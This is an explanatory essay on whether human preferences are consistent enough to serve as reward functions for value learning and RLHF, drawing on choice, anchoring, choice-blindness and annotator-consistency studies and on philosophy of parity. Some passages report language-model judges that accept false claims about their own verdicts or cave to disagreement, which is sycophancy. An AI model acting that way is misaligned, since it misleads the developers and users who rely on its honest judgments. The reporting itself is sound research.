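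If his ranking changes from day to day, the minimum is much lower. He ranks soup above salad on 60% of days and salad above pie on 70%, so the two must overlap on at least 30% of days, and on those days he also ranks soup above pie. Regenwetter and colleagues use the general form of this limit, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

| How often he chooses soup over pie | What could explain it |
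|---|---|
| 70% or more | One ranking with independent noise |
| 50% to 70% | One ranking, if some pairs are harder to compare than others, or a changing ranking |
| 30% to 50% | A changing ranking |
| Less than 30% | A contradiction, or a changing ranking with slips on top |

The last row is a weak point in any attempt to prove a contradiction. Suppose his true preferences put soup above salad on 80% of days, salad above pie on 80% and soup above pie on 60%, which is exactly at the limit. If he also picks the wrong dish a quarter of the time when choosing between soup and pie, he will choose soup only 55% of the time, and his observed choices will break the limit. Birnbaum has made this kind of argument against several reported cycles.

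### How many cycles survive

Most of the evidence for cycles disappears when choices are tested against the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data from the eight participants in Tversky's gambling experiment and found that six violated the inequality, but only one did so by clearly more than chance could explain, and a second was borderline. Iverson and Falmagne had earlier found an error in Tversky's own test, and in their reanalysis only one of his five violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

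Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. One student showed statistically significant violations of the limit in both cash sets, and no other student did in any set. The sample was small, but in simulations the test rejected 77% of 1,000 patterns drawn at random from outside the limit. Violations close to the limit would be harder to detect.

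This is a strong case for transitivity, but it doesn't give inverse reinforcement learning the reward function it needs. To defend the idea that a person has a sensible ranking at each moment, Regenwetter and colleagues allow the ranking to change between moments. Someone who fits their model may want different things on Monday and Wednesday. As with the commuter's trains, the learner is missing a detail. It would need to know where the adviser teaches to discover that she values a short walk.

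The experiment also does not test completeness, because participants had to choose one gamble in every pair and could not say they were indifferent or undecided. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this format forces completeness onto the data, and they recommend letting people express indifference.

Later work partly supports Tversky. His first participant's data show why the same results can support both sides. This participant chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time, *d* over *e* 85% and *a* over *e* 15%. The sum in the triangle inequality is 115%, which exceeds the limit by the equivalent of three choices in 20. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that violations as large as this participant's, taken together, would occur about a third of the time even if his preferences were always transitive. But failing to reject a model is different from supporting it. In *Violations of transitive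 preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) instead compared how well different models predicted the participant's choices. A model with no restrictions did about ten times better than one with changing transitive rankings.

Ranyard and colleagues examined data from 116 participants in Tversky's experiment and four replications. About a fifth were best described as comparing gambles one feature at a time, weighing the difference in prize against the difference in odds, in a way that breaks one or both of the transitivity conditions. This can produce cycles because a large difference may count for more or less than the small differences that make it up combined. For most of these participants, the data gave strong evidence against the transitive models.

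Another approach uses the time people take to answer. People usually decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when they are most likely to slip, so cycles caused by slips should contain slow choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked at two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, participants broke weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average, and in just over half of those every choice was faster than the participant's median. In the second, they broke it in about 47 of 306, and in 90% of those every choice was fast.

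That simple count doesn't rule out changing preferences, since the adviser would answer quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, which they argue people with transitive preferences would pass even if their choices were noisy and their preferences changed. They still found a substantial proportion of cycles. In many of these, much like the car buyer, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, then gave up the whole improvement in odds at once to get the large prize back. The conclusion depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, which is well established on average but is still an assumption about the planner.

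A minority of people probably make truly circular choices among gambles designed to elicit them. Most people's choices fit transitive rankings, though those rankings may change.

### Measuring the size of an inconsistency

Counting violations treats a trivial lapse and a serious one alike. Economists can measure the size of a violation using shopping decisions instead of choices between pairs. Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she spends £10 on four apples and two loaves. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8 and kept £2. If she likes having more to spend, Monday's choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies that she prefers Tuesday's.

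The critical cost efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear. With £8 instead of £10, she could only just afford the other day's basket, so her index is 0.8. Someone whose choices all fit one utility function (economists' term for a reward function over goods) scores 1.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports this kind of test on 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average index was 0.88, which means that, on average, people's choices would fit some utility function if they were allowed to waste about 12% of the budget. The index varied considerably, and an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

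For value learning, this is some of the best evidence that a single function can be a useful approximation. It comes from a broad sample of adults instead of screened students, and the score is related to something outside the experiment. But a high score means only that *some* function fits. A person who put everything into the first account every time, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1, but few people would think those choices showed what that person values. All 25 decisions also had the same format and took place in one sitting, so the test couldn't detect preferences that depend on how or when someone asks.

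### Choosing and pricing

People's preferences can depend on the kind of answer they are asked to give. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with almost equal average payouts. For example, one bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

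Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was much rarer, and 144 students never made it. Simple random errors would not favour one direction so heavily.

This could be another kind of cycle, but it could also come from imprecise valuations combined with a tendency to overprice the long shot, perhaps because a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars on offer. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the pattern and timed the choices. People took longer when their choices contradicted the prices they had given, as they would if the two bets seemed close in value.

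On this account, a person can have an ordinary, if vague, preference for the safer bet and still put a higher price on the long shot. A learner will infer that she prefers long shots if it is given only her prices, and safer bets if it is given her choices. Treating the price as the distorted answer is plausible here, but it is a normative assumption.

### The same outcome in different words

Changing only how two options are described can reverse which one most people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. A different group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths.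 Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

The outcomes are the same in both versions, so a consistent reward function must rank them the same way in both. Each person answered only one version, so the result directly describes groups, not individuals. But if the groups were alike, about 72% of people would choose the certain option in one wording and 22% in the other, so at least half would change their answer with the wording. The result doesn't show which people would change, or which answer they would stand by after seeing both versions.

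This is harder to dismiss as noise than a cycle among gambles, because the shift is large and everyone can see that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. A changing ranking doesn't rescue a consistent reward function either, since what changes the ranking is the wording. (Other experiments, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay or people defend a choice they never made, raise the further possibility that some preferences did not exist before the question.)

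### Plans that change when the day comes

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will plan to be patient and then change their minds. In *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people free film rentals. Most people picked something light to watch immediately, such as *The Breakfast Club*, but over 70% of the films picked four or more days ahead were serious, such as *Schindler's List*.

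A stricter test is to have the same people make a choice twice. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tedious tasks between two dates, then divide them again when the first date arrived. The second time, participants assigned about 9% less work to the first date. In a companion study with money, the shift was very small. One possible reason is that people can receive money today and enjoy spending it later, whereas boring work is unpleasant while they are doing it.

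A learner therefore can't measure someone's present bias once, with money, and assume that the same figure applies to diet or work. The experiment also gives some evidence about which decision to trust. People who shifted more work away from the present were more likely to want a commitment that would hold them to their earlier plan, which suggests that at least some of them regarded the later choice as the lapse. But the wish to commit is also a preference held at a particular time.

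### People and models as judges of AI answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose between pairs of answers, so the natural test of consistency is to show an annotator the same pair twice. Published agreement figures more often compare one annotator with another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this figure can't measure how often an annotator would choose differently on seeing the same pair again.

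Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed language processing research and found that studies rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. In their own experiments with four labelling tasks, people gave a different answer the second time in about 25% of cases. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how consistently people make those comparisons.

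Repeat agreement is also a crude measure of consistency. If an annotator picks her favourite of two answers with probability p, independently each time, she will agree with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 75% then means she picks her favourite about 85% of the time. But an annotator who prefers blunt medical advice when fresh and gentle advice when tired will always agree with herself if both sessions are in the morning, and never if one is in the morning and the other late at night. A useful study would have to record her condition and repeat each pair many times, as Tversky did with his gambles.

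Developers can easily repeat questions when a language model does the judging. The September 2026 study *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* repeatedly asked seven models that anyone can download to compare jokes, potential victims in a driverless-car dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In one violation of strong stochastic transitivity, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' choices remained significantly intransitive when the prompt's wording and the order of options stayed fixed.

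Such violations could occur because a model switches between rankings or because it contradicts itself. The researchers favour the first explanation. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which in most cases predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could produce the same pattern.

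The study applied the same method to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three rankings. The main ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives. Because the answers came from many people, the rankings may belong to different groups of people, and the result doesn't show whether any one person switches between them.

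If a developer uses such a model in place of human annotators, its judgments may come from different rankings, and a Bradley-Terry reward model will average them into scores that match none of those rankings. An individual ranking may not represent a coherent set of values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Choosing the most consistent model as the judge would not solve the problem. Three models had a single ranking of the isotopes, and the researchers suspect these models knew too little about half-lives to be confused in more than one way.

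## Experiments in which questioning creates or changes preferences

The questions could have produced most of the inconsistent answers in the choice experiments by distorting preferences that already existed. Many psychologists conclude, more radically, that people often had no preference until someone asked.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people facing an important, complex or unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a career or surgical treatment, form a preference on the spot and rarely consult a ready-made ranking. The result depends on the form of the question, the time available and the reasons that come to mind. He illustrated this with three baseball umpires, and thought the evidence favoured the one who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," over the one who calls them as he sees them and the one who calls them as they are.

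One of his examples concerns two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. For example, someone who thinks the two would be equally good if that programme cost $40 million should reject it at its actual price of $55 million. The researchers suggested that people who have to choose look for a good reason, and saving lives is an excellent one, whereas people filling in a number have to work out a trade-off.

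People may give conflicting answers because they construct their preferences when asked, or because something distorts preferences they already have. If the preferences already exist, the answers should converge as people gain experience and are penalized for mistakes. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated the reversals between choosing and pricing bets by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted from the start, or they may only have learned to give matching answers. An experimenter can tell which happened by starting people from different arbitrary points and checking whether their answers converge.

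### Prices that begin with an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product for that amount, and then named the most they would pay. The purchases were real. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and the rules made stating one's true maximum the best strategy.

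Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product. Those in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggested that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one, which would explain how their answers could be both arbitrary and orderly. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits set the price at $25. That price falls inside both ranges, so her existing preferences don't determine her answer. Her first answer is therefore close to arbitrary, but her later answers have to be consistent with it. If she says yes to the ordinary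 wine at $25, she has to say yes to the better one too, and any maximum she names later has to be at least $25, with a higher maximum for the better wine.

Someone who remembered all her past choices and wanted to be consistent would therefore never violate transitivity, even if she had no preferences beforehand. This weakens the evidence from consistency tests. The Dutch adults whose spending decisions nearly fitted a utility function may have been following long-held preferences or their own first few answers.

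Ariely and colleagues then replaced the products with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and could be sampled before people valued it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. All participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the 10-cent group. Everyone asked for more money for longer noises, and the two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds.

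Auctions did not close the gap between the low and high groups either. Participants considered a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid for listening. Bids converged within each group, but to a level that depended on the group's starting number. The average payment was 8 cents a noise in the low groups and 59 cents in the high ones. In another experiment, participants considered three different amounts in turn. Those who went from 10 cents up to 90 asked for 45 cents at the end, and those who went from 90 down to 10 asked for 63. The first number had more influence than the last, as it would if people treat their own early answers as precedents.

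In a version of the noise experiment that used larger payments and social security digits, participants also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The digits changed the price they demanded but had no detectable effect on the ranking. Their dislike of the noise was already fairly definite, but they may not have known how to convert it into money. People may therefore give a learner more stable answers when they compare experiences than when they name prices. However, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people seemed to have no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

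### Weaker results in later studies

Attempts to repeat the anchoring experiments have produced mixed results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares two close replications of the shopping study. Bergman and colleagues found an effect for five of six products among 116 Swedish undergraduates. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits, and found no effect for any of six products among 78 Americans. Field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none.

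In new experiments with 392 undergraduates, Yoon and colleagues tested two possible reasons why earlier anchoring results varied so much. A social security number might seem more meaningful than a number from a computer, and a classroom exercise might seem less suspicious than a laboratory. Neither difference explained the variation. The experiments found strong anchoring, near the middle of the range of earlier results, and the numbers had more influence when they fell among the prices people would plausibly pay. This fits the idea that an arbitrary number affects a person's valuation only within the range of prices the person hasn't ruled out.

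The noise experiments are also in dispute, and the argument about lasting precedents depends mostly on them. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of them in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reported that it failed to replicate, and urged caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

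*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of judgments of all kinds, found a large effect overall, even after allowing for extensive publication bias. But it also found evidence of smaller effects, or none, where the anchors were random numbers or participants had money at stake. The shopping study had both features. An irrelevant number probably shifts what many people will pay, but a threefold difference in price may not be typical.

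It is also unclear how long a constructed preference lasts. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. Simon concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them later. The noise experiments took about 25 minutes, and the precedents they created may have faded soon afterwards. However, a reward model trained on annotators' answers continues to reflect those answers even if the annotators' preferences later change.

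### People who defend choices they never made

People can also be wrong about why they chose something, or even about what they chose. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences between the stockings instead.

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked participants to choose between photographs of faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

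Hall, Johansson and Strandberg later reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, which may matter more to people than a face in a photograph. Participants noticed only between a third and a half of the changes. This was a higher rate than for faces, as one would expect if people have firmer views about morals. Some participants defended the opposite of the position they had just taken on a contested issue.

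The altered preference can also last beyond the conversation about it. When people later chose between the faces again, their choices reflected the swaps, and in a political version of the experiment, reversing people's answers shifted how they said they intended to vote. People in these cases seem to infer what they prefer from what they believe they chose. A later choice or a stated voting intention is weak evidence of a lasting change in values, especially since the preferences in Simon's experiments faded quickly.

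### Swapping an annotator's choice

Wu applied the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and picked the better answer in each pair. They then had to justify ten of their choices, each on a page that showed only one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of the ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

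Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

Wu also had language models compare each justification with both answers, and checked the classifications by hand. In 69 of the 182 undetected cases, the person's reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they had apparently kept their first judgment. In 42 cases, the reasons came from the substituted answer, and in the other 71 they were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). Only the 42 are clear cases of people adopting a new position, which is 21% of all swaps, compared with the 91% that went undetected. Some of the others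 may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since reporting a mistake by the website takes more effort than writing a sentence and moving on.

Wu's experiment found that many annotators hold their verdicts so weakly that they will let the opposite verdict stand. This does not mean that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong, because in real annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the platform records the verdict before any justification. Measuring how often annotators would reverse a verdict unprompted would require asking them the same questions a second time, which Wu leaves to future work.

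### Language models as replacement judges

Developers who distrust human annotators can have a language model judge answers instead. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly smaller or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had picked an answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly thanked it for picking the other one and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the experimenter, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases, more often when their original preference was weak.

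A model can correct the mistake by rereading its earlier reply, without any insight into its own preferences. Wu therefore ran a version in which the first reply contained only the label of the chosen answer. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the mistake 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. But only four of the fifteen models became significantly easier to mislead, one became harder, and six still caught nearly every mistake.

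Open disagreement had a much broader effect. The experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. The same tendency appears as flattery when people use chatbots. A developer can avoid both problems by recording the model's first verdict and never disputing it, so these results are mainly a concern for systems in which judges discuss their verdicts with people or other models.

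### What unreliable verdicts do to the reward

To see how unstable verdicts would affect training, Wu reversed a random share of the verdicts on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, then fitted two Bradley-Terry reward models. The usual quality check is accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the reward model agrees with the human verdict. The smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the verdicts reversed, and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But the average difference in score between the better and the worse answer shrank quickly, halving with 16% of the verdicts reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

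The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose annotators prefer one answer 90% of the time, which implies a gap in score of ln 9, or about 2.2. If one verdict in six is reversed at random, the recorded rate of preference falls to

5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

and the gap falls to about 1.2. The better answer still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't register the change. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors are random, the order of the two answers survives and only the size of the gap suffers.

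A smaller gap can do harm if other influences outweigh it, but halving every reward does not change the ranking of policies. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, picked the answer that each reward model scored highest, and judged it with the reward model trained on the original labels. Picking answers this way helped less as the share of reversed labels grew. With 50% of labels reversed, it did not help at all and longer answers tended to score higher, although the reward model's own scores for the picked answers still rose with the number of answers available.

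Errors concentrated on close calls did far more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of verdicts where the two answers were closest in score, the smaller reward model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of new pairs. Reversing half of all verdicts at random, which leaves no information in the labels, produced only slightly more disagreement, at 44%. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps produced 23%. This is troubling because a person's verdicts are likely to be least settled on close calls.

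Even so, the link between the two halves of the study is indirect. Wu never trained a reward model on the fifty participants' verdicts, and set the corruption rates by design instead of measuring how often annotators change their minds. The reward models had at most 2 billion parameters, while commercial ones have 7 billion to 70 billion or more. The larger of Wu's two models tolerated twice as many errors, so bigger ones may tolerate even more. The study also optimised by picking the best of several answers, which is milder than full reinforcement learning.

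### Real, constructed and absent preferences

Wu's study treats an unstable verdict as a corrupted label, as if a correct one existed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first ask whether an annotator's response expresses a preference at all. They distinguish four cases:

- **A genuine preference** stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what the person does.
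- **A constructed preference** reflects real considerations, but which ones the person weighs depends on the occasion.
- **A non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task demands it. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in 1964, after finding that many people's replies to the same political questions were only weakly related from one survey to the next.
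- **A measurement artefact** comes from the task itself, as when someone misreads the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 instances, the same person rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

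Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at answers that had changed, so the 25 cases do not mean that 57% of all annotations are empty. The classification also relies heavily on their own judgement, because two scores 33 points apart look the same whether the person had no view or two competing ones. They decided by the content and counted a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about, which is a sensible but normative assumption.

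Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot would be. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. More inconsistent people rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

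If the errors were random and centred on a shared opinion, leaving people out would not shift the average in one direction, so the shift is good evidence against treating inconsistency as plain noise. It is weaker evidence that the remaining verdicts are better, because someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent but gives the developer no information. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

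The anchoring experiments also suggest that consistency tests can miss arbitrary valuations. A student who always prices the better wine above the ordinary one will pass such a test, although the level of both prices came from her social security number. Repeating the question in the same session would not expose this either, since she remembers her first answer. A useful test has to vary the anchor and leave enough time for her to forget that answer.

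Ghafouri and colleagues recommend training on genuine preferences. They advise interpreting constructed preferences with caution and improving the questions that produce them, and they advise excluding non-attitudes or giving them little weight. The case for excluding non-attitudes is strong, because a Bradley-Terry model would wrongly treat them as indifference.

Dropping constructed preferences as well would be a mistake. If Slovic is right, they are most common in important decisions, such as those about careers and medical treatment, so a learner that ignored them would learn mostly about trivial preferences. They also contain some information. A patient who prefers surgery when a doctor describes survival and drugs when the doctor describes recovery evidently cares about both. The learner could keep both answers with the wording that produced each, instead of averaging them.

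But a learner that asks such questions helps create the preference it records. Slovic quotes advice that designers of surveys about the value of nature should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who thought that doctors who ask patients to decide are in the same position and should help them consciously, without dominating them. On this view, a good process brings in the relevant considerations and lets people see how their answers combine. Deciding which considerations are relevant requires a further normative assumption.

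### Changing a belief and changing a value

An AI system can argue as well as ask questions. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that language models can be substantially persuasive about politics after further training, a result that Wu cites. When an argument changes what someone says or does, it may have changed either their beliefs or their values, and the difference is crucial for value learning.

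Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give to a charity that treats a disease. She values a cure at 10 points and the money at 3, and she thinks her gift has a 20% chance of paying for a cure. The expected benefit is 2 points, so she keeps the money. A chatbot then persuades her that the chance is 50%, which raises the expected benefit to 5 points, and she gives. Her reward function hasn't changed. Suppose instead that the chatbot doesn't change her 20% estimate, but tells her moving stories about patients until she values a cure at 25 points. The expected benefit is again 5 points and she makes the same gift, but this time her reward function has changed.

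An experiment that measures only opinions or donations can't separate changes in belief from changes in values. Researchers could partly separate them by also asking the participant for the probability before and after. They could also stipulate the facts ("suppose the chance is 20%") and see whether she still gives, or correct a false claim later and see whether her decision reverts. The distinction is less clear in choice blindness, where people acquire a false belief about their own earlier answer and then seem to adopt the preference that goes with it. If they return to the old preference when told about the swap, the change was mostly in belief. If they keep the new preference, they have come to value something different.

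A learner that treats every change in choice as a change in values may wrongly avoid telling the woman that the charity works, so as not to influence her. If it instead treats every change as the result of better information, it may wrongly conclude that her response to the moving stories shows what she wanted all along.

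## Philosophical arguments about incomplete and changing values

In most of the experiments on constructed preferences, people answered quickly and under an experimenter's influence. With more time and better questions, they might have settled on a ranking of their own. Several philosophers argue that even a careful, well-informed person may have no complete ranking of her options, and that her ranking may change as she ages without the earlier or later one being more truly hers.

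### Two careers and a small raise

A graduate has job offers from a law firm and a philosophy department. She has thought about them for months and doesn't believe either career is better than the other. The law firm then adds $1,000 to its offer. She is pleased, because the same job with more money is better, but she is no closer to a decision.

If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the money would have settled the matter, since anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses this example to explain the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. If A is the law career, A+ is the same career with the extra $1,000, and B is the philosophy career, the argument runs as follows:

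1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

No reward function can satisfy the first three statements. Statement 1 requires R(A) = R(B) and statement 2 requires R(A+) > R(A), so R(A+) > R(B), which contradicts statement 3.

The Boltzmann model has the same difficulty. Suppose the graduate would choose law over philosophy half the time, and the better-paid law job over the original one 99% of the time. With β at 1, the reward gaps are 0 and ln 99, so the model predicts that she would also choose the better-paid job over philosophy 99% of the time. If she is still torn, the real figure will be close to 50%. A single complete ranking could still explain her choices if some pairs are harder to compare than others, so those choices can't prove that her ranking is incomplete.

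### Ignorance, incomparability, parity and vagueness

Perhaps one career really is better, or they are exactly equal, and the graduate just can't tell. The legal philosopher Donald Regan defended this reading, which would save the reward function. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and it is hard to see who could correct her about what tastes better to her. (When the philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that she might have forgotten the coffee by the time she drank the tea, Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.)

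Chang extends the reply to harder judgements by imagining a committee that studies everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither is more talented. She takes this careful comparison as positive evidence that neither is better, and argues that anyone who disagrees has to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. But the reply is less convincing for careers than for drinks, because the graduate doesn't know how either career would turn out.

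Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), claimed that such options are incomparable, meaning that none of the three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them, and that reason can't guide the choice. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and supposes that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to the dreadful Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with each one above that, up to Michelangelo. She calls the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo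 parity.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about small differences, which critics dispute. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the claim exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else exploits the vagueness of "heap". *Parity and Comparability* objects that the claim may beg the question, since it leaves very little room for incomparability from the start.

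John Broome suggested that the word "better" is itself vague. If the salary of a very badly paid law job rises a dollar at a time, the job is at first worse than the philosophy post and eventually better, yet no single dollar seems to make the difference. On Broome's view, it is neither true nor false that the law job is better for some range of salaries, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang denies that her examples are borderline cases of this kind.

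The four readings call for different help. If the graduate is ignorant, an assistant should look for more information about the two jobs. If the careers are incomparable, or "better" is vague, no amount of research will produce an answer. If they are on a par, Chang believes that a justified choice is still possible, but that a standard utility function can't represent her attitude. Only the first reading fits a single reward function. (Researchers have built formal models that leave such pairs unranked.)

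### Preferences that change over a lifetime

Even if the graduate could rank everything today, she might rank it differently in twenty years. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks for it as a corrupted later self.

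The example casts doubt on the preferences of the later self, who wants to keep the land. Parfit thought that the wife might reasonably see her promise as one made to the young man, which the older man can't release her from. But the older man could also call the younger one naive. Both men know what they want, and someone with a complete record of their behaviour could tell when the change happened but not which of them she should obey.

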